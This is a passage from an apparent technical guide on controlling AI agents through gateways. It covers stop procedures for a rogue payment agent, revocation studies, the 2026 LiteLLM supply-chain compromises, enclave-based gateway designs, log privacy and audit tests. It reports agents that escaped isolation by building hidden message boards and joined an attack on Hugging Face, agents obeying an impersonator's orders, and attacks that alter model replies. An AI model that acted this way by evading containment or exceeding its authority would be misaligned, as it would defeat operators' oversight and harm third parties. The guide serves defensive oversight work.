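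In a related test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini checked the health of a server. None of the 20 agents mentioned the notice when it appeared in the output of a command. All 20 mentioned it when it appeared in the conversation, but they still finished the job. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs when the notice appeared in a command's output.

Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the 23% is a poor guide to how often a current agent would obey. An organisation that relied on agents obeying would have to repeat the test for every model it used. A gateway's refusal, like the interceptor, works whether or not the model obeys. The gateway also runs outside the agent program, so the organisation doesn't have to build anything into each agent's loop. Because the interceptor reacts to text in a tool's output, anyone who could put the triggering text on a web page could stop an agent that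 read it.

### The stop procedure

Suppose the bank from the earlier examples has a registered agent that pays suppliers. At 10:00 a clerk notices that it has been paying forged invoices. By then the agent has sent one more transfer, scheduled 40 others for midnight, started a script that emails suppliers, and handed work to three subagents. The bank should take these steps in order:

| Step | What it stops | What can survive it |
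|---|---|---|
| 1. Suspend the agent's identity | The issue of new credentials | Credentials the agent already holds |
| 2. Refuse new model calls | New decisions made through the gateway | Plans and scripts the agent already has, and models it can reach another way |
| 3. Refuse new tool calls | New actions through the gateway | Calls the gateway has already forwarded, and tools the agent can reach another way |
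| 4. End open streams | Live conversations and unfinished replies | Anything already sent |
| 5. Cancel queued work | The 40 transfers due at midnight | Jobs that another system has accepted and won't withdraw |
| 6. Confirm that nothing is still running | Nothing, but it shows which steps to repeat | Activity on routes nobody knows about |

If one gateway handles both model calls and tool calls and checks the agent's status on every call, the first step also completes the second and third. If the gateways are separate and the agent is moving money, staff shouldn't wait for the model gateway to respond before contacting the tool gateway.

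Shutting down an agent's process isn't enough, because somebody or something may start it again. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened at OpenAI in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, agents that were supposed to be isolated left each other messages in a shared software repository. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository, but within two days newly started agents had built another message board. About 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Suspending an agent's identity would stop it for longer, if new copies of the agent must use the same identity.

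### How long the refusal takes

If the gateway looks up the agent's status on every call, it can refuse the very next one. But a gateway that checks tokens offline, as PayPal's does for internal platforms, won't know that the bank has suspended the agent. If the agent has just received a token valid for 15 minutes and makes a call every five seconds, the number of further calls it can make is:

15 × 60 ÷ 5 = 180 calls

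The bank can shorten this delay with a deny list of agents whose tokens the gateway must refuse even if they haven't expired. If the gateway downloads the list every 30 seconds, the agent can make about six more calls (30 ÷ 5). This figure and the one without the list are both worst cases. If the suspension comes at a random moment, the agent makes on average about 90 more calls without the list and three with it.

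An agent that makes ten calls in parallel every five seconds could still make 60 calls before the list arrives. The gateway also needs a rule for when it can't download the list. If it kept using an old copy indefinitely, the limit would go back to 180 calls, or more if the agent could still renew its token. It could instead refuse all calls once its copy is more than two minutes old, but then a fault in the list service would stop every agent at the bank. For payment tools, where a single call can do serious harm, it is better for the gateway to look up the agent's status on each call.

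### What carries on without the model

Work that the payment agent has already started can continue after the gateway refuses its model calls, as with the shop's pricing script. The transfer it has already sent will arrive unless the bank can recall it. The payment system will send the other 40 transfers at midnight, perhaps under its own identity instead of the agent's. The email script is still running on the agent's machine. The tool gateway will refuse any messages the script sends through it with the agent's credential, but if the script uses an ordinary mail server, somebody has to shut it down.

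*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that what revocation can prevent depends on how far an operation has progressed, and that it can't recall information somebody has already received. If the script has emailed one supplier's bank details to another, the bank can only deal with the consequences.

An agent framework's own cancel command may not stop all unfinished work. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested cancellation in six open-source frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. The tests used no AI model, only small programs that recorded exactly when an action took effect. In every framework, at least one kind of action could take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. In the Python frameworks, this happened when a tool ran on a separate thread, which the cancellation didn't interrupt.

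Khan then built a gate outside the frameworks that must approve every action before it runs. It blocked all the late actions and added about a millisecond to each write.

Cancelling work on another system is no more certain. As Zhan and colleagues note, a server that receives an MCP cancellation may ignore it. A2A, a protocol through which agents give each other tasks, guarantees only an attempt to cancel. It also has no command to cancel all tasks at once, so the operator has to find and cancel each one. The bank should therefore check the payment system to see whether the 40 transfers are gone, rather than rely on a reply acknowledging the request.

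### Subagents and backup models

Suspending the payment agent's identity also stops the three subagents' calls if they share that identity. If each has its own, they can keep making calls and even renew their credentials. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns of subagents that keep running unseen after their supervisor has gone, and recommends passing the stop signal down to them.

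The gateway can stop a suspended agent's subagents if each subagent's token also names the agent that gave it the work. It then checks every agent in the chain and refuses the call if any of them is suspended. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes another method, in which a subagent's credential stays valid only while its parent regularly proves that it is still running. Once the proofs stop, the credential expires within a known time. An organization using this method would have to reject proofs from a suspended parent, since the parent's process may still be running.

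A subagent may also work for more than one parent. Suppose one of the three subagents checks tax numbers for both the payment agent and a purchasing agent that has done nothing wrong. Suspending the subagent would also interrupt the purchasing agent's work. *VERA* (2026) proposes withdrawing a single link between two agents. In this example, the subagent would lose the authority it got from the payment agent but could still work for the purchasing agent.

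Developers often set up an agent to switch to a second model when the first doesn't answer. If both models are behind the gateway, refusing the agent's identity blocks its calls to both, but if staff have only blocked the first model, the agent will switch to the second. If the second model is outside the gateway, such as one on the agent's own machine, the bank has to rely on refusing tool calls.

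The gateway should refuse a suspended agent's calls with a 401 or 403 error, which a well-written program treats as final. Many programs respond to a 429 error, which means "too many requests", by waiting and trying again.

### When a revocation is complete

A large organisation may have many gateways, and each must be notified when an agent loses its access. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) consider a system in which an identity server sends each revocation to relay servers, which pass it on to the gateways. They divide the process into six stages. The identity server records the revocation (C0) and queues a message (C1), then a relay acknowledges the message (C2) and saves it (C3). Every gateway installs the block and returns a receipt (C4), and no forbidden action takes effect during a set period (C5). Liu, Yu and Zhang count the revocation as complete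 only when the server has recorded it, every gateway has sent a receipt, and separate records of files and databases show no forbidden changes.

The test ran on 16 cloud machines with two relays, each responsible for four gateways. In the faulty condition, one relay accepted and saved the revocation message but couldn't contact its gateways. The identity server had no indication that the revocation had failed, yet 112 of 225 calls still went through and took effect. The result was identical in all 30 rounds and on a second set of machines. Half of the calls got through because of how the researchers divided them between the relays, so the figure doesn't indicate how often such faults occur.

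Liu and colleagues also revoked the access of a GPT-4.1-mini agent partway through file and database tasks. When the revocation reached the gateways, the agent made 31 more calls across 20 runs, and the gateways refused them all. When the revocation reached only the relays, the agent made 344 more calls, and 145 changes took effect. The earlier estimate of six calls therefore assumes that the deny list reaches the gateways. Each gateway should report which version of the list it is using.

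*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) sets a broader standard that includes queued and delegated work. Under this standard, a revocation is complete when the withdrawn authority can't produce any new protected action on a listed system and there is a record of every action accepted before that system began refusing. Work that has separate, valid authority may continue. If evidence is missing, the result is "indeterminate", and waiting longer doesn't make it a success.

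Their example resembles the midnight transfers. A controller cancels a task, revokes its token and sees its process exit, but a queue has already accepted a message that another worker will act on. In tests on one machine, a worker scheduled an action before the stop. The action still took effect in both cases where the controller only cancelled the task, and in the one case where the controller withdrew the authority centrally. It failed in all four cases where the system that would carry out the action also had an instruction to refuse it. All 17 test cases matched the predictions, but the actions were simulated, so the tests don't show how a real payment provider would behave.

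The bank should have its payment system check at midnight whether the agent that scheduled each transfer is still active. The 40 transfers would then fail even if somebody forgot to cancel them.

To complete the sixth step of the procedure, staff should send every gateway a test call under the suspended identity, check that the payment queue is empty and the agent's processes have ended, and watch the network for connections to model providers. Neither paper's standard covers a gateway or queue that is missing from the organisation's list.

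### Blocking an agent in Microsoft's systems

Customers can block an agent in Microsoft's registry, Agent 365, or disable the agent's identity in Entra. According to Semperis, blocking the agent in the registry stops people from installing or using it in supported Microsoft 365 products. Disabling its Entra identity stops it from signing in and getting tokens.

Blocking an agent in Microsoft's admin centre also disables its Entra identity, if it has one, and lifting the block re-enables the identity. But disabling the identity in Entra leaves the agent available in the registry, and people can try to use it until it fails to sign in. An agent that is only in the registry has no Entra identity, so blocking it doesn't affect any credentials it got elsewhere. The bank should decide who may lift a block, because somebody tidying up the registry could re-enable an agent's identity during an investigation.

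Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes how an Entra administrator can disable one agent or a whole blueprint, or use policies that refuse tokens to every agent in the organisation. One policy covers agents working as themselves, another covers agents with their own user accounts, and a third stops people from signing in to agents. These measures are designed for agent identities and don't cover older agents that run under ordinary application identities.

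The policies block new tokens, so a gateway that checks tokens offline could still accept one issued before the block. Microsoft advises running each policy first in a mode that only reports what it would block, so the bank should create and test the policies before it needs them. Microsoft also warns that blocking agent identities may lead teams to build agents under ordinary application identities, which are harder to recognise as agents.

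### Who may order a stop

Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that a stop button is of little use unless an organisation has settled who may press it, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts. Perez had two AI models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly the technical means for agents and the legal authority for harms such as fraud and deepfakes.

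The law gives little guidance on stopping an AI system. Perez examined 40 AI laws, policies and other governance instruments, and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but doesn't specify who may order a stop or when the system may restart.

A California rule on oil refinery shutdowns is a useful model. The rule, adopted after a fire at a Chevron refinery, lets any employee recommend a shutdown and lets the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. At the bank, the clerk who spotted the forged invoices should be able to report them to someone who is always on duty. That person should be able to suspend a single agent immediately, without finding its owner first. Stopping every agent should take two people, because a mistaken or malicious order could halt much of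 the bank's work.

The registry has to verify who gave a stop order. In a case Perez cites from *Agents of Chaos*, the study behind some of Kodathala's tests, a stranger changed their display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent then followed the stranger's instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrator rights. The bank should therefore send stop orders to the registry and never rely on a message to the agent. Staff should sign in with a physical security key, and the registry should record who gave each order and why. An agent shouldn't be able to suspend other agents or reactivate itself. An automatic alarm could have its own identity, with permission to suspend agents but not to restart them.

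Arranging the authority to stop an agent is harder when the agent belongs to somebody else. In the July incident, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents. A company under attack can refuse calls to its own systems, but only the operator can suspend the agent's identity everywhere. A verifiable identity on each call would at least show whom to contact, although an attacker would have good reason to omit it.

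### Halting an agent in the middle of a task

A sudden stop can itself cause harm. Perez gives the example of a crude oil train parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in 2013. The engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also relied on its air brakes. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters followed railway instructions and shut it down, which cut off the air supply to the brakes. The train later rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people.

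Stopping an agent can also leave its work half done. It may have taken money from one account without yet adding it to another, or locked a set of records that other programs need. The bank can prepare by giving each agent two kinds of stop. In an immediate stop, the gateway refuses all the agent's calls. In an orderly stop, it refuses new tasks but allows a few listed tool calls, such as unlocking records, for a minute or two. If an attacker may be controlling the agent, an ordinary program with its own identity should do the cleanup instead.

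Whether to refuse an agent's calls immediately or let it finish its current work first depends on what it would do in the extra time. If it is paying forged invoices at $2,000 a minute, letting it run for five more minutes could cost up to $10,000, far more than paying a clerk for a few hours to repair a half-finished batch. If its only fault is writing clumsy emails, it makes sense to let it finish updating the accounts.

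The bank also has to decide how many other agents to stop. Zhan and colleagues studied a smart-home service in which an assistant had read a faulty schedule. When the alarm came late, blocking only the source of the schedule let through 13 wrong commands to a lamp. Blocking every device prevented those but also stopped ten correct commands from an unrelated agent. Their system, Airlock, records which agents have read which data. It blocked all the wrong commands and let the ten correct ones through. In a larger group of 63 agents, however, the records arrived too late, and only one of 22 runs was free of faulty actions after the alarm. Without such records, the bank should stop any agent that may have used the payment agent's output and can do serious damage.

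Restarting the agent is also risky, because it may have no record of whether its last payment went through and could pay the supplier twice by trying again. Khan found that LangGraph can repeat an action when a paused run resumes, because it reruns the interrupted step from the beginning. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* recommends giving each operation an identifier that stays the same across attempts, so the payment system can recognise a repeat. Before reactivating the agent, the bank should check which payments went through and fix whatever let the agent accept forged invoices.

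## Protecting the gateway and the people whose calls it records

The gateway is an attractive target because whoever takes it over can stop or impersonate any agent and rewrite the log. Even if nobody attacks it, the gateway builds up a detailed record of what named people and agents asked for.

### What an attacker gains

Credential brokering stores provider keys in the gateway instead of in the agents. This protects the keys if an agent is breached, but an attacker who breaks into the gateway may get all of them. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* describes a 90-day operation in which the security company Wiz set up decoy AI services and recorded sustained attacks on gateways and MCP servers.

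The gateway can also read everything that passes through it. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a gateway ends the agent's encrypted connection and opens a second one to the model provider. Between the two connections, each prompt and reply is in plain text, along with any password the agent has read from a file.

An attacker who controls the gateway can change the model's replies as well as read them. If a reply contains a command for a coding agent to install a software package, the attacker can substitute a malicious package with a nearly identical name. The altered command is correctly formed and the agent never receives the original, so it installs the malicious package. A tool gateway won't catch this if the agent runs the command on its own machine. The attacker can also alter only some replies, such as those that mention a certain tool, so that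 an auditor's test calls look normal.

*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) looked for such behaviour in 428 services that resell or share access to models. Nine added malicious code to replies, 17 used Amazon credentials that the researchers had planted, and one took cryptocurrency from a planted wallet. The services came from online shops and public forums, so these rates don't apply to a company's own gateway. The researchers also ran poorly secured decoys, which strangers used for their own agents. Across 440 Codex sessions, 99 credentials passed through the decoys. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran without human approval, so nobody would have checked an altered command.

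### The LiteLLM compromises of 2026

On March 24, 2026, an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of the LLM proxy LiteLLM to PyPI, the public index where developers get Python packages. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the attacker had obtained an upload token through Trivy, a compromised security scanner. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) adds that the project ran Trivy in its build process, and that the attacker bypassed this process and uploaded the packages directly.

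FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* explains that the malicious code in version 1.82.7 was hidden in `proxy_server.py`, part of the gateway, and ran only when a program loaded the proxy. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs every time it starts, so installing the package was enough for the malicious code to run.

FutureSearch, a company that uses LiteLLM in its product, discovered the attack when a plugin in an engineer's code editor installed LiteLLM automatically. A bug made the malware keep starting copies of itself until the machine crashed. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) lists SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and environment variables (where gateways often keep provider keys) among the data the malware collected. If the malware found a Kubernetes credential, it read all the secrets in the cluster and tried to install a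 back door on every machine there.

Accounts differ on how long the packages were available and how many people downloaded them.

| Source | Time available | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 |
| NHS Digital | 2 hours 59 minutes | Not given |

The second-hand figure of 47,000 downloads in three hours is therefore wrong. It seems to combine FutureSearch's count for 46 minutes with the longer period in NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*. PyPI's figures are the best available, because PyPI removed the packages and keeps the download records. PyPI received its first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, but FutureSearch's timeline puts the quarantine before that.

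The number of downloads doesn't show how many organisations were affected, because an automated build system may download the same package many times a day. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) gives a better idea of the scale, although it says only that the credentials "may have been" exposed. Organisations that ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the gateway, were not affected because the image used fixed versions of its packages.

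In April attackers used a different route, through the identity check itself. *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (Paganini, 2026) describes a flaw in the code that checks callers' API keys. A caller could send database commands in place of a key, then read and possibly change the gateway's database. Attackers were exploiting the flaw within days of its publication.

The second malicious release came on October 21. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that in May LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. The company removed the file but never revoked the key. In October an attacker used the key to steal a token from the tool that controlled LiteLLM's code repositories. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious version, 1.107.0. Within about four and a half hours of the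 upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models those logins could access.

This time LiteLLM's own release system built and signed the malicious version, according to KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026). It stayed on PyPI for 1 hour 44 minutes, and this time the Docker images were affected too. The malware also took provider keys from the gateway's database. LiteLLM had begun signing its Docker images after the March attack, but a signature only identifies who released a program and doesn't establish that the program is safe.

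A waiting period would have helped in both cases, because the malicious releases were gone within hours. PyPI recommends setting installers to ignore versions less than, say, three days old. But a strict delay would also have held back the fix for April's flaw, so urgent security updates need a faster route with human review. An organisation should also let the gateway connect only to approved addresses, which would have stopped the malware from sending stolen keys to the attacker's server. Stolen keys are of little use elsewhere if the provider accepts them only from the gateway's address.

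### Running the sensitive part in isolated hardware

These precautions make a break-in less likely, and two research designs try to limit what an attacker can do after one. Both use an enclave, an isolated part of a machine whose memory even the machine's administrator can't read. In a process called attestation, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the program inside the enclave and signs a statement containing it.

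Xie and colleagues assume an attacker who fully controls the gateway's host machine, including its software, databases and network traffic. They assume that the model provider is honest and the enclave hardware is sound. In their design, AEGIS, a call goes through these steps:

1. The agent's owner reviews the enclave's published source code, rebuilds it and notes the fingerprint.
2. A small program beside the agent asks the enclave for its signed statement. If the fingerprint doesn't match, the program sends nothing.
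3. The prompt travels through the host in encrypted form. The enclave asks the host whether to accept the caller and which provider account to use, without revealing the prompt.
4. The enclave sends the prompt unchanged to a provider on its built-in list, returns the reply unchanged, and tells the host how many tokens the call used.

All four attacks tested, including altered tool calls and stolen secrets, worked against an ordinary gateway and failed against AEGIS. AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, including 2 milliseconds from the enclave. The delay rose to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request, which matters for agents with long conversations. Even that is small compared with the model call itself, which usually takes a second or more.

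The agent's owner still has to trust the hardware maker, the provider and the review of the enclave's code. That code is only 851 lines long, so a review is realistic. When the researchers planted ten flaws in it, Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten.

*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) also addresses a gateway that misreports what it did, for example by using a cheaper model and charging for a better one. It assumes an attacker who controls the host and can delay, replace or suppress messages and records. With each request, the agent sends a contract that states which providers and models the gateway may use, in what order, and at what price. For example, the contract might allow provider B only after provider A has timed out. The enclave follows the contract and signs a record of the providers it tried, the tokens used,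 the charge and a hash of the reply. The agent's software then checks the record against the contract and the reply it received.

This raised the 95th-percentile delay by 0.442 milliseconds compared with a plain gateway when handling one request at a time. Wang and Tian measured this on a single Apple computer without an enclave, so it isn't comparable with AEGIS's figure. They also completed 30 live requests through a real enclave on Amazon's cloud. Their design still relies on the hardware, the enclave's code, the agent's checking software and the provider. It can prove which model the gateway requested, but not which one the provider ran.

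| What an attacker in control of the host can do | Ordinary gateway | AEGIS | Wang and Tian's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read prompts and replies | Yes | No | No |
| Alter a tool call unnoticed | Yes | No | No |
| Steal provider keys | Yes | Yes, the host stores them | No, only the enclave can read them |
| Secretly switch providers | Yes | Yes, within the built-in list | No |
| Accept an unregistered agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
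| Block calls | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Both designs leave the host to authenticate callers, so neither protects the rule that only registered agents may call. To protect it, an organisation would have to move the credential check into the enclave and have the registry sign its list of active agents. The enclave would also have to reject an outdated list, or the host could keep a suspended agent working by withholding the new one.

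Another drawback is that AEGIS forwards prompts unchanged, so it can't mask personal data as PayPal's gateway does. Adding masking would mean more code to review. Enclaves also don't remove the risk of a malicious update. Such an update would change the enclave's fingerprint, and agents would refuse to connect until a reviewer approved the new version, but a careless reviewer could approve it.

### The privacy cost of identified calls

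When Ana, the bank's loan officer, uses the mortgage assistant, the gateway can record every prompt under her name. Over a year, the log might show when she works, which rules she keeps forgetting, and what she wrote in a draft complaint about her manager. It would also contain details of customers' debts and illnesses. Agents such as Codex resend the conversation with each call, so one sentence at the start of a 60-call task could appear in the log 60 times. Recording only the agent's name would still identify Ana if she is its only user.

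Companies have good reasons to identify callers. In LiteLLM's example, several business units share a finance agent, and the company has to know who started each request to apply the right permissions and charge the right budget. The bank could not have stopped the agent that paid forged invoices without knowing which agent it was. Attribution can also protect staff, as in Cloudflare's example of Joe, whose name was on thousands of tickets that his agent had closed.

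An employer could use a complete log of prompts for purposes it never announced, such as ranking employees by how often they ask for help. A thief who copied the log would get everyone's conversations with their names attached. Staff who think their manager reads their prompts may switch to a chatbot on their own phones, and the gateway would then cover fewer calls.

Most of the benefits of attribution come from knowing who made a call, and most of the harm to privacy comes from storing what it contained. Flanagan's question about why a service wants an identity is useful here. To refuse, charge for or stop an agent, the gateway needs the agent's identity but doesn't need to keep the prompt. The bank could therefore identify every call and store very little content:

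| Record | Who can read it | Kept for |
|---|---|---|
| Time, agent, code for the person, model or tool, token total, decision | Security and billing staff | 13 months |
| Amount and recipient of each payment | Security staff and auditors | As long as other payment records |
| Prompts and replies, only for agents under test or investigation | Two people acting together | 14 days, unless an investigation needs them |
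| List that matches codes to people | A privacy officer | 13 months after the last call |

The retention periods are only suggestions, and the bank should base its own on how long problems take to appear. LiteLLM exposed its key in May and the attacker used it in October, so 90 days of records would not have covered the leak. Backup copies have to expire on the same schedule.

The first row contains no content, and the code keeps Ana's name out of everyday use. The bank should store prompts in a separate system, linked to the call records only by a random number, so that access to one system doesn't give access to the other. This separation isn't perfect, because people often sign their names in prompts. Credential brokering gives a similar benefit outside the bank, since the provider receives Ana's prompt under the bank's key rather than her name.

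Records that leave out the text of prompts and replies can still reveal it. Some organisations may want to store a hash of each prompt, so that they can later prove what an agent sent. Wang and Tian point out that anyone who can guess the prompt can confirm the guess by hashing it. A manager could test whether Ana had typed "Write my resignation letter". A hash that also depends on a secret key prevents this, as long as the manager doesn't have the key. Xie and colleagues warn that the text of a streamed reply can be reconstructed from the size and timing of its pieces, even when the reply is encrypted. The log should therefore store these figures only as totals for each reply.

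### Tests for an auditor

Anderson's requirement that a checkpoint be tamper-proof applies to the people who run the gateway as well as to outsiders. An auditor can test this in a copy of the production system:

1. **Rebuild the program.** Build the gateway from reviewed source code and compare its hash with that of the running copy. A valid signature isn't enough.
2. **Offer a bad update.** Publish a harmless but unapproved version to the place where the gateway gets its updates. The gateway shouldn't install it.
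3. **Plant markers.** Put a different made-up phrase in a prompt, a reply and a provider key, then search everything the host's administrator can read. When Wang and Tian did this, a plain gateway exposed all three markers and their design exposed none.
4. **Alter a reply.** Ask an administrator to change one tool call on its way back to an agent. The agent's software should reject it.
5. **Readmit a suspended agent.** Ask the same administrator to let the agent back in without using the registry. The attempt should fail, or at least set off an alarm that the administrator can't silence.
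6. **Delete an hour of the log.** Somebody should notice from records kept elsewhere, such as the provider's usage report.
7. **Send data out.** Try to connect from the gateway to an unapproved address. The network should block it.
8. **Look up one person's prompts.** Try it with a single staff account, then search the backups for prompts past their deletion date. Both searches should find nothing.
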